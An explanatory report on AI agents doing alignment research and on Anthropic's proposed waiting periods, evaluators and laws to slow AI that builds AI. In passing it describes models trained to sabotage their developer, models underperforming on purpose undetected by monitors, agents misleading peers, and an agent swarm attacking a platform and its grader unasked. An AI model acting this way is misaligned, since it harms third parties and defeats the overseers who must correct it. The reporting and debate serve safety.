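The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors found the initial ideas sensible and similar to their own, but they rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

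The agents gave up on good ideas too early. They tested their most ambitious hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, got disappointing results and moved on to something less interesting. The agent studying personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could work. One author called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

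The agents also made poor use of good criticism. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later raised, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent, so more computing power would probably not have helped much.

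Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders had their own preferred approach and knew that an AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that several of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. To check whether the agent software caused the problems, the team repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its own software and saw most of the same problems. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited the model's ability to do frontier AI research. The results may therefore understate what Anthropic's staff could get from Claude.

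Even so, the contrast with the August study is hard to dismiss, because both studies used Opus 4.8. When the model had a score to improve, it tried about 150 methods for each failure and kept getting better, but without a score it couldn't tell a dead end from a badly designed experiment. According to Clubic, Clark also wrote that the agents' lack of creativity had increased his doubts.

### Which parts of the plan the experiments test

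Anthropic's plan depends on many copies of an AI system doing alignment research faster than people can. The two Anthropic studies support this well for problems with a reliable score. But capabilities research benefits too. In *Athanor* (October 2026), four agents spent 104 hours and about $12,000 training a small open model on six tasks, and raised its score from 15.9 to 67.3. The developer's trained version scored 66.5. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities on harder failures, because some of these failures may appear only when an agent works for days, which would make each experiment much longer than half an hour.

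People would still have to decide what to measure. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from having ideas to designing good tests, since an agent can't work on a fault that has no test. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), also from October, studied how agents create benchmarks and found that people still played a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. A lab might therefore automate the search for fixes and still have too few people who can identify what needs fixing.

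The evidence on whether people can check the work is mixed. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them, but they could compare every method with known correct answers. Bowkis and colleagues worry about errors in research where nobody has such answers, and neither Anthropic study tests that case. AI may not yet be much help with the checking, since *Aligning Autoresearch* also reports that current agents are not good enough at locating cheating in research.

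None of these experiments shows what would happen if the AI researcher were working against its overseers. In Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and didn't flag either of two harmless ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing. In March 2025, Anthropic had found that models could deliberately underperform in machine-learning experiments without simple AI monitors detecting it.

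Working in teams could make this worse. A dishonest agent could use the shared forum to mislead the others by reporting only some of its results or making its own direction look more promising. *Inter-Agent Influence* (November 2026) adapts the April set-up to examine this kind of influence between two agents. Anthropic has also found that teams of agents can produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do.

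In the plan's last stage, each model helps align a more capable successor. Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 tested one step of this kind, but the two models were nearly equal in ability and people had already described the faults to be fixed. To test a series of such steps, Anthropic would have to let the resulting model do the alignment research on the next one, then look for faults that neither model had been told to fix.

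## The limits Anthropic proposes on AI that builds AI

In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same. By the end of November it had delayed a model on its own, and Amodei was asking Congress to limit the speed of AI development by law, though he still opposed stopping it.

### Three futures and a conditional pause

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes three ways the next few years could go. In the mildest, which it considers unlikely, progress stalls, giving governments the most time to adapt. Anthropic expects a lot to change even then, as people adopt the models that already exist. For example, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks, and defenders now struggle to patch flaws as fast as AI finds them.

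Anthropic thinks the evidence points to a future in which AI does most of the development work while people set the direction and judge the results. A company of 100 people might then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. An authoritarian government would gain as much, and Anthropic mentions that it could surveil whole populations and tailor propaganda to each person.

The remaining possibility is full recursive self-improvement. Computing power and the efficiency of algorithms would determine the pace of progress, and people would mostly oversee a "virtual lab" run by AI. Anthropic is least certain about what would happen to alignment. Models might discover solutions that people have missed, or be wise enough to stop if they couldn't find any. Alternatively, the rare misbehaviour of today's models might become more frequent and harder to understand with each generation, until people lose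 control. Anthropic adds that people might fail to build the tools needed to tell which of these was happening. This seems to me the best reason to set limits early, because a company without those tools would get no clear signal to stop.

Anthropic concluded that slowing down would "likely be a good thing" if done effectively. A single company could pause immediately, but Anthropic thinks this would mainly change who is in the lead. It gave much the same reason in February for dropping its pledge to pause. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses the June offer as "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival will always refuse to slow down. The criticism is harsh, but no system that could have met Anthropic's condition existed in June.

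### What a verified slowdown would take

A pause would require several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. They would have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Each would also need evidence that the others had stopped.

Suppose three companies agree not to start a larger training run for six months. Each has to know that the others aren't running one in their own datacenters or on chips rented elsewhere, and that they aren't using the six months to prepare a leap ahead. The last is probably the hardest to check, because small experiments on better algorithms need few chips and look like ordinary work.

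Anthropic says that violations are harder to detect for AI than for most weapons, and that verifying compliance is harder still. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and the chips have many legitimate uses. A developer that cheated while the others stopped could take the lead. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles, as a sign that verification isn't impossible. But such verification systems took decades to build, and Anthropic doesn't think the world has that much time.

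Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies*, a reply to one of Amodei's earlier essays, proposes a United Nations process on verification and an international body with the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary. Countries outside the Western alliance would be more likely to accept such a body, but it is hard to see how anyone could set it up within the one or two years in which Amodei thinks powerful AI might arrive.

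### Why Amodei wants to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for a slower pace. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that in July, without being asked to, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents also tried to break into the program that was grading them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

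Amodei thinks earlier calls for a pause, such as the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, made little sense because researchers couldn't have done much with the extra time. Models couldn't yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying them for alignment would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models can do both, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment research, before models become critically capable, could greatly reduce the risk.

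He uses "pacing" to mean that companies continue training models but take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and that outsiders confirm they have done so. He proposed starting with outside evaluators embedded in every frontier company. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. The United States would meanwhile try to coordinate with China.

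According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the co-founder thought companies should set voluntary standards without waiting for legislation. He also wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China and on unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of someone else's. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the development of frontier AI needed pacing.

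### What is in force, promised and proposed

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a proposed federal law and lists steps that Anthropic was taking on its own. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presents these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | In force, though perhaps with less access than promised |
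| Next pretraining run moved from November to January | In force; Anthropic may extend the delay |
| Hold on general release of new frontier models | In force |
| Technical staff moved to safety and security | Dozens moved, more than 100 others moving |
| 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps with capabilities research | Promised, as an experiment |
| Slowing or pausing if other leading developers verifiably do so | Expected by Anthropic since June, but nobody can yet verify it |
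| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every frontier company | Proposed law |
| Risk assessments before training, outside tests and a power to block models | Proposed law |
| No model above certain capability thresholds without better safeguards | Proposed law, with no thresholds specified |

**Embedded evaluators.** Amodei bases this proposal on bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside a bank alongside its employees. Embedded evaluators would check whether a company trains and safeguards its models the way it claims to, report incidents, and examine training processes as well as finished models. Without them, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic was keeping its other promises. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September and has since begun working with some. But thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, which made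 the same commitment, is giving evaluators the full access an employee has, because the companies have intellectual property to protect. Anthropic had the same conflict with METR over the redactions.

Amodei says that no safety or security incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* lists what the company has been doing with the time. It has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models to make the weights harder for hackers to steal. It has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and it is replacing outside software with its own, partly written by Claude. Before using a major new training algorithm, it also assesses whether people could still monitor a model trained with it. Some senior team leaders are among the staff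 now moving to this work.

The delay covers only pretraining, so Anthropic can still improve its existing models through reinforcement learning. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic also pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model. The hold on general releases will last until the company is better at flagging misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

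Anthropic will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use, staff may use it for security, alignment and other safety work. Freedom Bunker describes the rule as already in force, but Amodei wrote that Anthropic "will adopt" it. Revistaeyn.com's *Anthropic pone un límite al uso de IA* (2026) reports that the company plans to publish updates as it adjusts the period.

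The exemption for safety work is sensible, since a rule that also stopped alignment research would defeat its own purpose. But safety work is hard to separate from capabilities work. If a new Claude speeds up the software for running alignment experiments, capabilities researchers can use that software too. Anthropic would also have to decide how to treat unfinished versions of a model, which staff could use before training officially ends.

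The proposed law would apply only to frontier companies. They would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security before training a new model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Regulators could then block training, internal use or release. thezvi supports all this but worries that companies could satisfy the requirements only on paper. He notes that Anthropic wrote a safety framework separate from its RSP to comply with California's AI law.

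Amodei prefers thresholds based on models' capabilities over caps on computing power. Capability thresholds track the danger more closely, since efficient algorithms can make a small training run produce a dangerous model. But a regulator can count chips before a run begins, and it can't measure a model's capabilities until there is a model to test. Under a capability threshold, blocking a run in advance would require relying on forecasts like those Anthropic redacted from METR's study.

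Amodei says full recursive self-improvement would be "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". He thinks AI can't yet do it but may be able to in the near future. His remedy is the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. This isn't a ban, and on its own it wouldn't stop a company from letting the model build its successor without human involvement after the wait.

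### How a waiting period would slow the loop

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which slows the chain reaction by absorbing some of the neutrons that would split more atoms. The waiting period similarly delays the use of each new model to build the next one.

The delay is shorter than the waiting period, because the company keeps working with its previous model. If the new model makes research s times as fast as the previous one did, and the company has to wait w days before using it, then the next model arrives later by

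delay = w × (1 − 1/s)

If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait costs the company 7 days. If it makes research only 1.2 times as fast, the wait costs about 2 days. (The formula holds as long as the next model takes longer to build than the wait lasts.)

The effect grows when the loop speeds up. Suppose every new model takes 120 days of research at today's speed, and each one doubles the speed of research once the company is allowed to use it. The table shows the day each model would be finished.

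| Model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 180 | 187 | 210 | 225 |
| 3 | 210 | 224 | 270 | 285 |
| 4 | 225 | 246 | 300 | 330 |
| 5 | 233 | 261 | 330 | 360 |
| 6 | 236 | 268 | 345 | 383 |

Without a waiting period, the company builds the sixth model in less than four days and finishes every later model, however many there are, before day 240. With any fixed waiting period, it can't finish an unlimited number of models by a set date, because the speed of research on a given day depends only on models that are at least 14 days old (or 60, or 90). The models would still come faster and faster, so the power to extend the period could matter more than its initial length.

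People would also have at least two weeks to study each model before it helped to build another. This becomes less reassuring late in the example because, with a 14-day wait, the company finishes the sixth model while the fifth is still in its waiting period, so evaluators would have to examine both at once.

The example exaggerates how fast the loop is today. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled over a year in which the company finished several models, so each model must have contributed much less than a doubling. If chips become the bottleneck, each generation will take longer, with or without a rule. At present the 14-day rule probably delays Anthropic by a few days per model. Its main value may be practice, since a company that has never kept a new model from its researchers will learn during those two weeks how they can still get access to it.

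### Too small a brake

Critics who share Amodei's fears mostly think he is asking for far too little. In September the mathematician Olle Häggström compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and took Amodei to be proposing 50. After the second essay, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, revised his estimate of Amodei's proposed speed to 85 km/h. He supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude once recursive self-improvement takes off. A 14-day wait for each would total 84 days, and the actual delay would be shorter.

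Amodei called the rule a first small step and recommended a far longer wait for the whole industry. In the example above, even a 90-day wait delays the sixth model by only about five months, less than the extra year or two he said in September that he hoped for. A much longer delay would have to come from his other measures, especially the power to block models, and he has left the thresholds for that to an agency.

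In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI helping on safety research. America's lead over China is much shorter, so he considers an international agreement probably necessary. He would pause AI R&D as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing.

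Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that powerful AI would bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe that. His rejection of a pause is hard to reconcile with the June essay, in which Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a temporary one. Perhaps he rejects only a pause that China doesn't join. thezvi asks him to say plainly whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party took part. The question deserves an answer because Amodei's first reason would not apply to such a pause, so he would have to rely on the other two.

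### Whether slowing down helps careless rivals

Anthropic has long used this argument against pausing alone, and the argument also applies to Anthropic's own delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that a Google manager had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

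Amodei wants the limits to be required by law. He doesn't think voluntary promises are enough, because a single company that ignores the limits could endanger the public even if all the others comply. A law would also remove most of the competitive disadvantage within the United States, because Google, for example, would have to wait as long as Anthropic. If the waiting period applies only to models well beyond the current frontier, the law might even narrow the gaps between companies, because it would delay the leader more often than a company that is catching up.

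A law wouldn't bind China. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and the 90-day wait in the example uses up about five months of it by the sixth model. He would make up for this by restricting chip exports and China's remote access to datacenters. thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does, partly because he doubts that China would push the frontier much further after catching up. If he is right, the United States has more room for caution. But nobody knows how quickly Chinese companies would speed up once their own models could do AI research, so a long American waiting period without an agreement with China would be a gamble.

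### Rules that favour incumbents

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video startup Argil, objects that only companies with large legal departments could comply with such rules. He argues that incumbents would help write the rules and then use them to keep newcomers out. He also complains that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off.

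Because the law would exempt smaller companies, Argil would probably never have to comply with it. A startup would face compliance costs only as it approached the frontier, and by then its legal fees would be small compared with its spending on chips. Amodei also wants to let states pass stricter rules in most areas, and to keep companies liable for harm even when they comply with the federal law. An incumbent looking for protection would normally want the federal law to override state rules and shield it from liability.

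Le Pogam's worry about officials is harder to answer. A regulator that can block a training run could favour one company over another or give in to political pressure. Amodei would require a defined administrative process for blocking a model, which should make arbitrary decisions harder but can't rule them out.

Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a commentary on a conservative site, claims that oversight would depend on organisations with personal or financial ties to Anthropic, its founders and its investors, and that the company would in effect choose its own inspectors. AI safety is a small field, so conflicts of interest are a fair concern. But METR, the evaluator Amodei names, takes no money from AI companies and has publicly criticised Anthropic's risk assessments. The proposal would also give government agencies a role. Congress could reduce the problem further by having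 the government assign evaluators instead of letting companies invite them.

### Warnings and the share price

Amodei published the second essay eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Tech Trenches suspects marketing, and points out that Anthropic had already told investors about the delay. In its S-1 of 26 October, the company listed as a risk that it had "recently" decided to delay pretraining a new base model by more than a month. After the shares began trading, the same delay was presented as proof of leadership on safety.

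But the earlier disclosure also counts in Anthropic's favour. The company made the decision before it sold any shares to the public, and told buyers that its safety measures could slow it relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, because the statement appears in a prospectus.

Its better objection is that nobody outside Anthropic can check the dates. They never saw the original schedule, won't see when pretraining begins, and have to take Anthropic's word for when the security work is good enough. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing the products that earn money. Embedded evaluators could settle much of this by publicly confirming the old and new schedules.

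The shares rose about 7% or 8% on the morning the essay came out. As Tech Trenches concedes, index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise is poor evidence that the warnings are good for business. Anthropic also gave up much more earlier in the year, according to Amodei, when it held Mythos back from February to June and probably lost much of a several-month lead.

### Racing to the top

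All these measures are based on Amodei's theory of how Anthropic makes the world safer, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He expects that if the company shows a responsible practice works, others will copy it to compete. For example, he asks new employees who joined because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

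OpenAI promised to accept embedded evaluators soon after Anthropic did, which is good evidence that companies sometimes copy each other this way. But Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. thezvi therefore thinks Anthropic pulls other companies into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade, because he considers even the best current practices woefully inadequate and because Amodei admits that a company can set an example from second place.

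Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that executives at other AI companies were objecting to a view they considered common inside Anthropic, that humanity should give up some decisions to superintelligent AI. In *Being Against Handoverism*, thezvi suspects that this criticism comes largely from OpenAI, a competitor, so it deserves some scepticism. Leike has rejected handing over control.

Yet thezvi doesn't think that good intentions are enough for any of the companies. He argues that their leaders know most people don't want AI to take charge, but have no better plan for what happens after they build it. The only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad is not to build superintelligent AI at all. Amodei comes closest to accepting that alternative when he promises to stop if Anthropic no longer believes it can build AI safely, but thezvi doubts that the company would recognise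 the moment. Anthropic could make the promise easier to believe by publishing, before the next training run begins, which test results would make it stop.
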